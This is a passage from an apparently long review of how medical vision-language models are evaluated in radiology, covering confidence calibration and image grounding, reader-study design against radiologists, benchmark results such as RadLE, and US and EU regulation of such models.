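A more direct test is to change the image and see whether confidence drops. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) ran this test on four open-weight models with two sets of mammograms. The models had to judge breast density, choose a BI-RADS category, and give each possible answer a score from 0 to 100. A BI-RADS category is a standard code that summarizes a mammogram and guides what happens next. The researchers then removed the mammogram or replaced it with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image.

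Stated confidence did not fall as it should have, and sometimes it rose. However, the options included "None of the above", which was the right choice when there was no mammogram. High confidence in that choice would be appropriate, so confidence has to be interpreted together with the answer.

The models were also poor at reading the real mammograms. On one BI-RADS test, MedGemma-4B scored 42.4%, while always choosing the most common category would have scored 59.4%. It is less surprising that a model's confidence stays the same when the mammogram is removed if the model got little information from it.

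Xie and colleagues replace the original image with another real image, rather than a blank one, for which the same question has a different answer. They keep the cases where the model was right about the original and wrong about the replacement. Their score, CCG-AUC, is the share of these cases in which confidence was higher for the original, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't respond to the change.

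Two small models, Qwen3-VL-2B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, were trained to answer medical questions correctly. On test questions from SLAKE, their stated confidence had CCG-AUCs of 0.516 and 0.503, respectively, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

After Qwen was trained with RLCR, a method that also rewards calibrated confidence, its stated confidence was a fairly good guide to whether its answers were right (AUROC 0.822) but hardly responded to the image (CCG-AUC 0.533). The confidence may have depended on which kinds of question the model usually gets right.

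### Confident mistakes on brain MRI

*Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six vision-language models on 4,032 brain MRI slices and 70 control images. The questions covered the type of scan, the plane of the slice, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side the tumour was on. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

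| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence when wrong | Wrong with at least 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 0.307 | 96.8% | 33.0% of answers |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 0.381 | 94.9% | 42.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 0.361 | 91.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 0.272 | 81.9% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 0.404 | 92.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 0.361 | 84.4% | 35.7% |

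The most accurate model, Gemma-4-12B, also had the highest confidence when it was wrong. It got 33.0% of its answers wrong, and practically all of those wrong answers had at least 80% confidence.

The study doesn't report an AUROC, but its other figures show that Gemma's confidence could give a doctor only limited help. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most about 98% overall. Because it was 97% on wrong answers, it must also have been at most about 98% on correct ones. The confidence scores could still rank some wrong answers below correct ones, but a doctor looking at a single answer could hardly tell from its score whether it was correct.

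Medical training improved accuracy without lowering confidence in wrong answers. MedGemma-4B, a medical version of Gemma-3-4B, detected tumours with a balanced accuracy of 58%, against 46% for Gemma-3-4B, but its average confidence when wrong was slightly higher.

The researchers didn't swap or mask the MRI slices, so these results show whether the models answered correctly but not whether they used the image. For example, all six models were close to chance at identifying which side a tumour was on, but they could have either ignored the slice or misread it.

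### Do answers hold up better when the image is there?

A doctor could also challenge an answer and see whether the model keeps it. This would be a simple test of grounding if models defended grounded answers more firmly. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Conviction Without Evidence*, using the 60 Italian examination questions from their earlier study with either the real image or a blank placeholder.

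In one set of conversations, the researchers repeatedly asked the model whether it was sure and told it to reconsider. In the other, they falsely claimed that three specialists agreed on a different answer. The table shows how often the model changed its answer after the first challenge.

| Challenge | With the real image | With the blank placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
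| Three invented specialists | 94.4% | 98.1% |

The model was no more likely to change its answers when it had no image. After the simple question, it changed slightly fewer of them without the image, although the difference was not significant in the main test. The result for the invented specialists is hard to interpret because the model changed its answer almost every time, leaving little room for a difference. A second model changed its answers less often, but at similar rates with the image (34.2%) and without it (36.8%).

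This experiment is a limited test of grounding because the main model may have answered most of the questions from the text alone. For 38 of the 60 questions, it had consistently given the same correct answer with and without the image in earlier tests. If it relied on the text both times, its answers should be equally stable with and without the image. Only four questions had clearly needed the image. The model dropped its correct answer to all four at the first challenge, even when it had the image, but four questions are too few to support a conclusion.

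Challenging the model could also make its answers worse. Across both kinds of challenge and both image conditions, 100 answers to the 38 questions had changed by the tenth challenge, and 99 of them went from correct to wrong. Felizzi and colleagues chose questions the model had originally answered correctly, so this proportion would be lower in ordinary use.

The model's comments were more informative than its stability. With the placeholder, it said on 35 of the 60 questions that the image was missing or unusable before it was challenged, but it still answered 29 of those. It gave no warning on the other 25 questions. A warning is useful, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model used an image.

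### Training a model to give better confidence

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained models to state confidence that matches their accuracy. They presented each training question under four conditions, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered ten times under each condition, and the share of correct answers became the target for its confidence.

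Part of the training also compares the conditions. If a model is right 80% of the time with the image and 50% with a black one, its confidence should fall by 30 points. If it falls by only 5, from 90% to 85%, the penalty is the square of the difference:

penalty = (0.05 − 0.30)² = 0.0625

For MedGemma-4B, the method had these results on three sets of medical questions:

| Benchmark | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
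|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (also used for training) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On OmniMedVQA, ranking improved greatly but calibration became slightly worse. SteerConf, which asks the model for its confidence in several ways and combines the results, had a much lower ECE there (0.050) but an AUROC of only 0.693. Senoglu and colleagues attribute this combination to confidence scores clustered around the average accuracy, as in the extreme case of Model A.

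On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, the training greatly reduced the model's overconfidence. Its AUROC remained at chance, though, so a user could tell from its lower confidence that its answers were often wrong, but not which ones.

The training also doesn't teach a model to flag ungrounded answers. If the model is right 80% of the time with the real image and 80% with a black one, its target confidence is 80% in both cases. Confidence should fall only if losing the image makes the answers less accurate. That is sensible for predicting mistakes, but it leaves a lucky or well-informed guess with high confidence.

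Xie and colleagues' own method, DualRead, trains small additional networks to predict from the model's internal calculations whether its answer is correct, instead of asking the model for a confidence score. The model itself is left unchanged. The networks use signals from just before and just after the answer, including signals from the image.

On SLAKE, which also supplied the training questions, DualRead had AUROCs of 0.952 for Qwen and 0.947 for MedGemma, with CCG-AUCs of 0.784 and 0.819. These results are the best evidence so far that a confidence score can respond to the image. On six other sets of medical questions, however, the average AUROCs fell to 0.666 and 0.647, and the CCG-AUCs to 0.624 and 0.634. The advantage may not come from DualRead's design, because SAPLMA, an older method that also reads internal signals, had an AUROC of 0.942 for both models on SLAKE and did slightly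 better than DualRead on the other sets.

### What confidence can still do

A model's confidence can be useful even if it doesn't reveal whether an answer is grounded. If wrong answers have lower confidence than correct ones, a hospital could send the least confident cases to a doctor first.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A doctor reviews the 300 answers with the lowest confidence and finds 120 of the mistakes. The other 700 answers contain 80 mistakes, an error rate of 11.4%, compared with 20% overall. If confidence were no better than chance at identifying mistakes, the doctor would find about 60, and the error rate in the other 700 answers would still be about 20%.

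Agreement between repeated answers can also provide a ranking. Xie and colleagues had the models answer each question eight times and used the agreement as confidence. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions not used in training, agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 with Qwen, compared with 0.728 for DualRead. With MedGemma, DualRead was slightly better, at 0.756 compared with 0.739. Measuring agreement requires no access to the model's internal workings, but it takes about eight times the computing. It also can't detect an ungrounded answer that the model gives every time.

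Because performance dropped outside SLAKE, a hospital would need to test the ranking on its own patients. It should choose the cut-off on one group of patients and measure the remaining errors on another. It should also calculate AUROC separately for each finding. Otherwise, a score that was always high for pleural effusion and low for fractures could look useful because the model makes more mistakes about fractures, even if the score were no lower for wrong fracture answers than for correct ones.

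To use confidence as evidence of grounding, researchers would also have to show that it falls when the finding disappears from the scan. This is clearest when the model gives the same answer with and without the finding and is right only when the finding is present, because a change of answer can't then explain a drop in confidence. Xie and colleagues score these cases separately. On the six sets outside SLAKE, DualRead averaged 0.561 for Qwen and 0.683 for MedGemma, with standard deviations of about 0.1 between training runs, so the Qwen result is hard to distinguish from chance.

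## What can comparisons with radiologists say about clinical work?

A reader study compares a model with particular clinicians on a fixed set of scans, which the clinicians interpret under controlled conditions. Lotfinia and colleagues' revised version, for example, used two board-certified radiologists and 200 scans. A hospital wants to know how the model would compare with radiologists in general, on the hospital's own patients and under normal working conditions. Whether a reader study can answer that depends mostly on its design.

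### What a sound comparison needs

Radiologists vary widely in accuracy, so a study that compares a model with them needs many readers. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008) had 28 readers interpret the same 200 mammograms. The readers' sensitivities ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificities from 34% to 85%. A model with a sensitivity of 80% could seem much better or much worse than radiologists, depending on which of these readers it was compared with.

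Adding more scans doesn't fix this. If every reader interprets every scan, the uncertainty in the readers' average accuracy has three parts:

variance of the average = (variance between readers ÷ number of readers) + (variance between scans ÷ number of scans) + (remaining variance ÷ number of readings)

Suppose the true accuracies of radiologists have a standard deviation of 8 points. With two readers, this variation alone gives their average accuracy a standard deviation of 8 ÷ √2 = 5.7 points, or a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, even if both read 10,000 scans. With 20 readers, the interval shrinks to about 3.5 points either way. A study with two readers can still show how a model compared with those two people, but it provides little information about radiologists in general.

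The answer key, or reference standard, should be independent of the readers. Molins and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer only if a tissue test had confirmed it, and as healthy only if no cancer appeared in the next two years. A key taken from radiology reports is weaker, and it can favour the model. If labelling software gets 10 of 100 scans wrong, a radiologist who is right about all 100 scores 90%. A model trained on labels from the same software might repeat all 10 errors and make 5 mistakes of its own. It would score 95% although it is right about only 85 scans.

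The share of positive readings that are correct also depends on how common the disease is. Of the 200 women in the mammography study, 30 had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Researchers have to include extra cancer cases because a random sample of 200 might contain one or none. The readers' average sensitivity was 84% and their average specificity 64%, so about 29% of their positive readings were correct. If 5 women in 1,000 had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 1.2% of positive readings correct. A study that reports how often a model's "Yes" is right, without adjusting for disease frequency, can make the model look far more useful than it would be in a clinic.

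Researchers who want to claim that a model is as good as radiologists also need to decide beforehand how much worse it could be and still count as equally good. Without that margin, they can present a small study's imprecise result as evidence of equality. If a model gets 70% of 50 scans right and radiologists get 80%, the 95% interval for the difference might run from the model being 27 points worse to 7 points better. The difference isn't statistically significant, yet the model could easily be much worse. Choosing the margin after seeing the results is hardly better than having none, because researchers can make it wide enough to fit almost any result.

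Finally, the model and the radiologists should have the same information. *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation* (Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4V diagnosed 69% of brain MRI cases when it received the images, annotations, medical history and a written description of the images. The description helped most, and GPT-4V did poorly with the image alone. Someone who could read the scan had written the description, so the 69% partly reflects that person's reading.

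Withholding the patient's history and earlier scans from both the model and the radiologists makes for a fair test of reading one image, but it takes away information that radiologists normally use. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* summarizes earlier studies of how previous mammograms affect breast screening. Most found that having them improved specificity and reduced false positives without changing sensitivity. A study without them would therefore tend to exaggerate how often radiologists raise false alarms, while the performance of a model that never uses earlier scans would be unaffected.

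### Reading in a study and reading in a clinic

Even a well-designed study may not capture how radiologists perform at work. The original evidence comes from *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008). Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a retrospective study, including ones they had personally read in the clinic. Gur and colleagues could therefore compare each radiologist's readings of the same mammograms in both settings.

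On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). A model that ties with radiologists in a laboratory study may therefore have matched a lower level of performance than they reach in the clinic. The greater variation between readers in the laboratory also makes a model more likely to outperform at least one of them.

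Readers may behave differently in a study partly because their mistakes don't affect patients. The 28 readers in the Spanish mammography study called back 36% of the healthy women, a rate that would overwhelm a real screening service. They may have expected a test set to contain more cancers than usual, and false alarms had no consequences for them.

The laboratory effect is a reason to be careful when interpreting ties between models and radiologists, but it can't be used to correct the results of other studies. Gur and colleagues tested nine people on one type of scan, long before vision-language models. The effect could be larger, smaller or reversed for chest X-rays. A model may also perform differently in the clinic, where it is given scans that researchers would have excluded for poor quality.

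### How often have studies met these conditions?

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of the image classifiers that came before today's vision-language models. Only 25 of the studies tested a model on data from a separate source, and only 14 of those compared it with health professionals on the same sample. In those 14, about a sixth of the studies reviewed, the models performed about as well as the professionals, with a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% against 86.4% and a specificity of 92.5% against 90.5%.

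*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomized studies. Nine were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the test before collecting the cases, and six took place in a real clinical setting. The median number of human experts per study was four. The reviewers judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias, yet 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians.

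Comparisons of generative models with physicians have many of the same problems. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*, Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 studies from many specialties, some with images and some with text alone. They rated 76% of the studies at high risk of bias. Physicians were 9.9 percentage points more accurate on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 points worse to 22.0 points better. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is also compatible with a large advantage for physicians. The models were significantly less accurate than expert physicians, by 15.8 percentage points.

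### Radiology's Last Exam

Some researchers have responded to high scores on common diseases by choosing harder cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five general-purpose models each gave a single diagnosis for 50 difficult cases (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays). They all saw one image per case and no patient history. An exact diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

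The same group tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on these cases two months later, in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

| Reader | Score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the programming interface | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, through the website | 51% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
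| o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

The radiologists' lead is too large to be due to chance, but the choice of cases may have increased it. Two radiologists chose the 50 cases, keeping only those that both had seen in the previous five years and that had one clear diagnosis visible in the image. Cases that radiologists get wrong but a model gets right were therefore unlikely to be included. The cases are also much harder than routine work, as Datta and colleagues intended, so neither the 83% nor the 30% is an estimate of accuracy in practice. The study does support the claim that the general-purpose models of mid-2025 were far worse than radiologists at naming unusual diagnoses from a single image.

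The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro outscored the trainees is less certain. In the original paper's breakdown by type of scan, the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these scores average 56%, not the reported 45%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives its overall score of 30%, so the method of averaging doesn't explain the gap. If 56% is the right figure, Gemini 3.0 Pro was about level with the trainees, since its score ranged from 52% to 60% over three runs. Either way, it scored more than 20 points higher than the best model of two months earlier, on cases the researchers had kept private.

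The second edition, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and changes the scoring. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each reader gives a confidence rating from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and nearly matched the radiologists.

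An invented example shows how these results fit together. Suppose a fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. One reader answers all 200 cases with full confidence, gets 140 right and 60 wrong, and scores (140 − 60) × 10 = 800. Another answers 140 cases with full confidence, gets 120 right and 20 wrong, says "I don't know" to the other 60, and scores (120 − 20) × 10 = 1,000. The second reader makes fewer correct diagnoses but scores higher.

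This scoring is closer to what a doctor needs, because a radiologist who isn't sure can ask a colleague or order another scan. But the ranking depends on the penalty for a mistake, which the researchers had to choose. Missing a ruptured blood vessel is worse than missing an old fracture, and no single penalty suits both. The strongest conclusion is that the best models now come close to radiologists in how many hard single-image cases they get right, but make more confident mistakes. The Decoder also reports that open-weight models and models built for medicine lagged much further behind. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, so the result for the leading commercial models doesn't apply to the kind of model a hospital might run on its own computers.

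### A model that beat radiology residents

*ReXVQA* (2025), which presents a set of about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies, reported a very different result. On 200 randomly chosen cases, MedGemma scored 83.84%, while the best of three radiology residents scored 77.27%. The abstract calls this a milestone at which AI exceeds expert human performance.

Residents are doctors still training in radiology, so "expert" overstates their experience. The difference can matter, since board-certified radiologists scored well above trainees in RadLE. Three readers are also too few to represent residents in general.

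The margin is also small. Both percentages are consistent with a total of 198 questions, of which MedGemma answered 166 correctly and the resident 153. If the two made their mistakes independently, chance could explain a gap of 13 questions. The gap would be stronger evidence if they had mostly missed the same questions, but *ReXVQA* reports that agreement between the models and the residents varied. However, picking the best of the three residents gave the human side a slight advantage.

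Random sampling is a strength here because nobody chose the cases for being difficult or for suiting radiologists. The result supports the claim that MedGemma did about as well as these three residents, or better, on this set of questions. It doesn't show that MedGemma reads X-rays as well as they do. The small text-only model in *MIRAGE* beat radiologists on chest radiology questions without seeing any images, so crediting a model's win over human readers to the scans requires a text-only control.

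### Harmful answers in neuroradiology

Meddeb and colleagues compared five models with five neuroradiologists, who had 8 to 17 years of experience, on 100 brain and spine cases from Radiopaedia, a public teaching website. Each case had one to four images and a clinical summary, which averaged about nine words. Two raters checked each diagnosis and judged whether it could harm a patient. A diagnosis counted as harmful if it missed an urgent condition such as a stroke, confused a benign lesion with a malignant one, or could lead to an unnecessary invasive procedure.

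| Reader | Correct diagnosis | Harmful diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (average) | 86.2% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 35% | 28% |
| OpenAI o1 | 27% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 23% | 32% |
| Grok-2-vision | 9% | 45% |

The models rank differently in the two columns. OpenAI o1 gave more correct diagnoses than Llama but also more harmful ones, so accuracy is an incomplete guide to risk.

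The harm figures need more caution than the accuracy figures. The neuroradiologists were wrong in 13.8% of cases but had a harm rate of 15%, so either the raters counted some correct diagnoses as harmful or the researchers calculated the two figures differently. The raters also knew which answers came from people and which from AI. One rater was the neuroradiologist who had chosen the cases, although according to another part of the paper, this person took no part in the scoring. The rates also describe harm that could have happened if someone had acted on the answers, since no patient received treatment because of them.

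The accuracy gap is much harder to dismiss. The models may have seen some of the cases in training, since they were public, and a neuroradiologist had picked out images that clearly showed the disease. Both should have helped the models, but they still fell more than 50 points short. But every patient had a disease, so the study can't show how often a model or a neuroradiologist would raise a false alarm about a healthy brain. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the RadLE results suggest that newer ones would do considerably better.

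OpenAI o1 did far better beside radiologists in another test. AuntMinnie's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* reports that o1 was about as accurate as two senior radiologists on 95 quiz questions from the 2024 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Datta and colleagues give its score as 59%. In Meddeb and colleagues' test, o1 was 59 points behind specialists. The two tests used different cases and readers, and the quiz used an exam format, whereas Meddeb and colleagues asked for a diagnosis with no options to choose from.

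### Examination questions and radiology reports

A model can score well on a radiology examination despite reading images poorly, because many of the questions have no image. In *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models*, Huang, Samvelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models that accept images. They used a 2022 American examination for radiology trainees, which has 42 text-only questions and 64 with images. The models answered 88% to 95% of the text-only questions correctly, but only 47% to 64% of those with images.

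Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% overall. In earlier research that Huang and colleagues cite, residents in their third year after medical school scored 61.9% on the same examination. But Claude's total was high because it answered 39 of the 42 written questions correctly. It got only 30 of the 64 image questions right.

More recent results are higher, but it is unclear where the answers came from. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 85.9% of 198 image questions correctly. Two radiologists who checked its explanations judged that it had identified the abnormality in 175 cases and described the right location in 189. So in at least 14 cases, it gave the correct location of an abnormality it hadn't identified. The wording of the questions may have revealed some of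 the locations.

Examinations work for people because a doctor who passes one usually has other skills that the examination doesn't test, but this may not be true of a model. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared how difficult questions in the Spanish specialty examinations were for human candidates and for models. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the same questions were hardest for both. A model and a doctor can therefore get the same total score with different strengths and weaknesses, and the total doesn't show what those are.

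Writing a report also involves work that an image question leaves out. The question usually shows one image that someone has chosen because it contains the answer. A CT or MRI examination can contain hundreds of images, and the radiologist has to find the few that matter or decide that none do. In the study by Meddeb and colleagues, a neuroradiologist chose the most representative images for the models, a step they acknowledge is already part of the diagnosis.

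The radiologist then has to interpret the finding for this patient. A small lung nodule that looked the same five years ago is probably harmless, but if it wasn't there last year, the patient may need more tests. The current image could be identical in both cases, so a question about that image alone can't test whether a reader would handle them correctly. The patient's history can also change the interpretation. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven older models on 180 clinical images with and without clinical context. The context made a significant difference to their performance, although even the best model was right only 29.2% of the time.

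A report can also be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer. It might describe the main finding correctly but put it on the wrong side, leave out a second finding, or not make clear that the patient needs treatment today. To compare models with radiologists at writing reports, researchers would have to give both groups the complete examination, the earlier scans and the patient's history, and then grade each whole report by what its errors would mean for the patient.

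### Why a model's score doesn't predict a radiologist working with it

Most proposals for using these models keep a radiologist in charge, so the relevant comparison is between a radiologist working with the model and the same radiologist working without it. A test of the model alone can't measure that difference, because the benefit depends on whether the model detects what the radiologist would miss.

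In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with pneumonia, a radiologist working alone finds 80. Model A finds the same 80 and 5 more. Model B finds only 70, but these include all 20 that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist could always tell when a model was right, Model A would raise the total to 85 and Model B would raise it to 100, so Model B would be the better assistant even though it finds fewer cases on its own.

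In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients under four conditions, with or without an AI system's predictions and with or without the clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The AI predictions didn't improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved assessments in some cases and worsened them in others.

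Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the predictions as independent evidence, although these were partly based on the same image features as their own judgement.

The second error is also double counting, but of the image rather than the patient's history. If a radiologist has already raised the estimated chance of pneumonia because of a pale patch, an AI prediction based on the same patch is no reason to raise it again.

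The AI in this experiment was a classifier that gave probabilities. A vision-language model also writes an explanation, which might help a radiologist spot a mistake or make the mistake more persuasive. The experiment was a laboratory study, so radiologists might use the same predictions differently when they are responsible for the patient.

Working with AI may also change how well doctors perform without it. The Decoder describes a Polish study from 2025 of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths was 22.4%, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, a radiologist's accuracy in a reader study today may not reliably predict how well they would catch a model's mistakes after several years of using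 it.

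## Should a grounding audit decide whether a model is deployed?

Two separate decisions determine whether a medical AI model reaches patients. The first is market authorization, in which a regulator, or in Europe an independent body approved by a national authority, decides whether a company may sell the model for a stated use. A hospital then decides whether to adopt the model, which patients to use it for and who checks its output. A grounding audit could be a condition of either decision, but neither US nor EU rules specifically require one.

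### What US and EU rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes most imaging AI through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that marks suspected abnormalities for a radiologist, US rules also call for tests showing that radiologists perform better with the software than without it.

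These requirements would already stop a model like LLaVA-Med-7B, since a radiologist would gain nothing from a model that always answers "Yes". A model that answers from the patient's history is harder to catch, because it can have reasonable sensitivity and specificity even if it ignores the scan. This was less of a concern when most imaging AI systems were classifiers that received only the scan.

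The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makes nonbinding recommendations about what companies should submit for an AI device. It includes a sample model card, a short summary of how a model works and how well it performed in tests. A later FDA agenda put the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

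The rules for generative AI, which includes models that write reports, are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the paper's framework as classifying devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Neither axis measures whether the output came from the scan. A tool that drafts reports for a radiologist to check would count as less independent than one that orders treatment, but the check protects patients only if the radiologist notices the bad drafts.

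RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, calls the FDA's approach competency-based. If that means testing a model roughly the way an examiner tests a doctor, the tests would need controls that give the model only the text, since models can answer many exam questions correctly without the images. At an October 2026 conference, US and UK regulators were still discussing how to adapt their frameworks, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

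In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from an independent organization called a notified body. The manufacturer has to provide clinical evidence that the product performs as intended and keep monitoring it after sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements on accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. These were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. A manufacturer could reasonably submit an image-swap test as evidence of robustness, but the Act doesn't mention one.

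### Is any vision-language model authorized for radiology?

No vision-language model appears to have FDA authorization to interpret scans. Several have a breakthrough device designation, which gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in review but does not allow the company to sell the product.

Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reported in March that Cognita Chest X-Ray had received the designation. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that First Read, which drafts text for chest X-ray reports, had received it too. Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, writes that such tools are challenging the usual methods of validation and regulation because they can process a whole image and draft many of the findings, whereas older software highlighted a spot for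 the radiologist to write up.

In November, a third company, Harrison.ai, announced an FDA breakthrough device designation for its report-drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). Harrison.ai states that the FDA has not cleared or approved the software, and that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization. Some of the other 84% may still be in development, so 84% isn't a failure rate.

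In September 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported that the FDA had cleared a chest X-ray product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. This clearance is not an exception, because the product is cleared to detect and locate suspected abnormalities, as older software does. The EU has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's, so it is harder to establish whether a notified body has certified a vision-language model for radiology there.

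Harrison.ai's early results show why evidence of image use would help a regulator. In a pilot study, radiologists who saw a draft finished their reports in about half the time. In the company's internal tests, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The 63% figure needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, because software that listed every abnormality for every patient would score 100%.

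The software also receives the patient's clinical history and earlier images and reports. Its draft could correctly mention an enlarged heart because last year's report did. A researcher could test for this by changing only the current scan and keeping the text and earlier images fixed.

### How the recommendation changed

In the June version of their study, Lotfinia and colleagues wrote that "Grounding audits, not accuracy, should gate clinical deployment". They took a milder position in the discussion section, where they described the audit as "a routine complement to accuracy rather than a replacement for it". They kept only the milder position in the revised version, in which they call accuracy necessary and recommend reporting an audit alongside it before deployment.

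The change makes sense because several of the June results changed in the revision. The June version found no statistically significant difference between a text-only model's accuracy and a radiologist's, but in the revised version two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 scans, 100 with the finding and 100 without, and both scored higher than every system. The revision also dropped the claim that models used the image least on portable scans, and it reversed the earlier result on confidence.

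The main argument for an audit still holds. A model that received no scans scored higher than two that did, and no one could tell from its accuracy alone that it had not seen any.

Reporting an audit's results is also much easier to justify than using them to decide whether a model is deployed. That decision would need a threshold, and neither version of the study connects a grounding rate to patient outcomes. Nobody knows whether a hospital would be safer with a model whose SSP is 40 points than with a more accurate one whose SSP is 25.

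### Four possible gates

Applying some invented thresholds to the revised version's results shows how much a deployment decision depends on the choice of measure. Neither Lotfinia and colleagues nor any regulator proposed these thresholds.

| System | Accuracy of at least 55% | CGR of at least 15% | SSP interval above zero | As accurate as both radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
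| Qwen3-VL-32B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

MedGemma-27B-text passes the accuracy threshold even though it never received a scan. Raising the threshold to 56% would exclude it, but only with this mix of questions. On the MS-CXR questions alone, where the answer is always "Yes", it would pass a threshold of 90%.

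**CGR.** The masking gate wrongly rejects the classifier, which can only use the image, and wrongly admits Mistral, which reacted to a black rectangle wherever it was placed. Requiring a minimum number of correct answers would exclude Mistral, which had only 25, but the classifier would still be rejected.

**SSP.** The four systems that use the image pass the swap gate, but they vary in quality. If MedGemma-1.5-4B's sensitivity and specificity both equalled its balanced accuracy of 57.4%, a "Yes" would raise the chance of pneumonia from 20% to only 25%.

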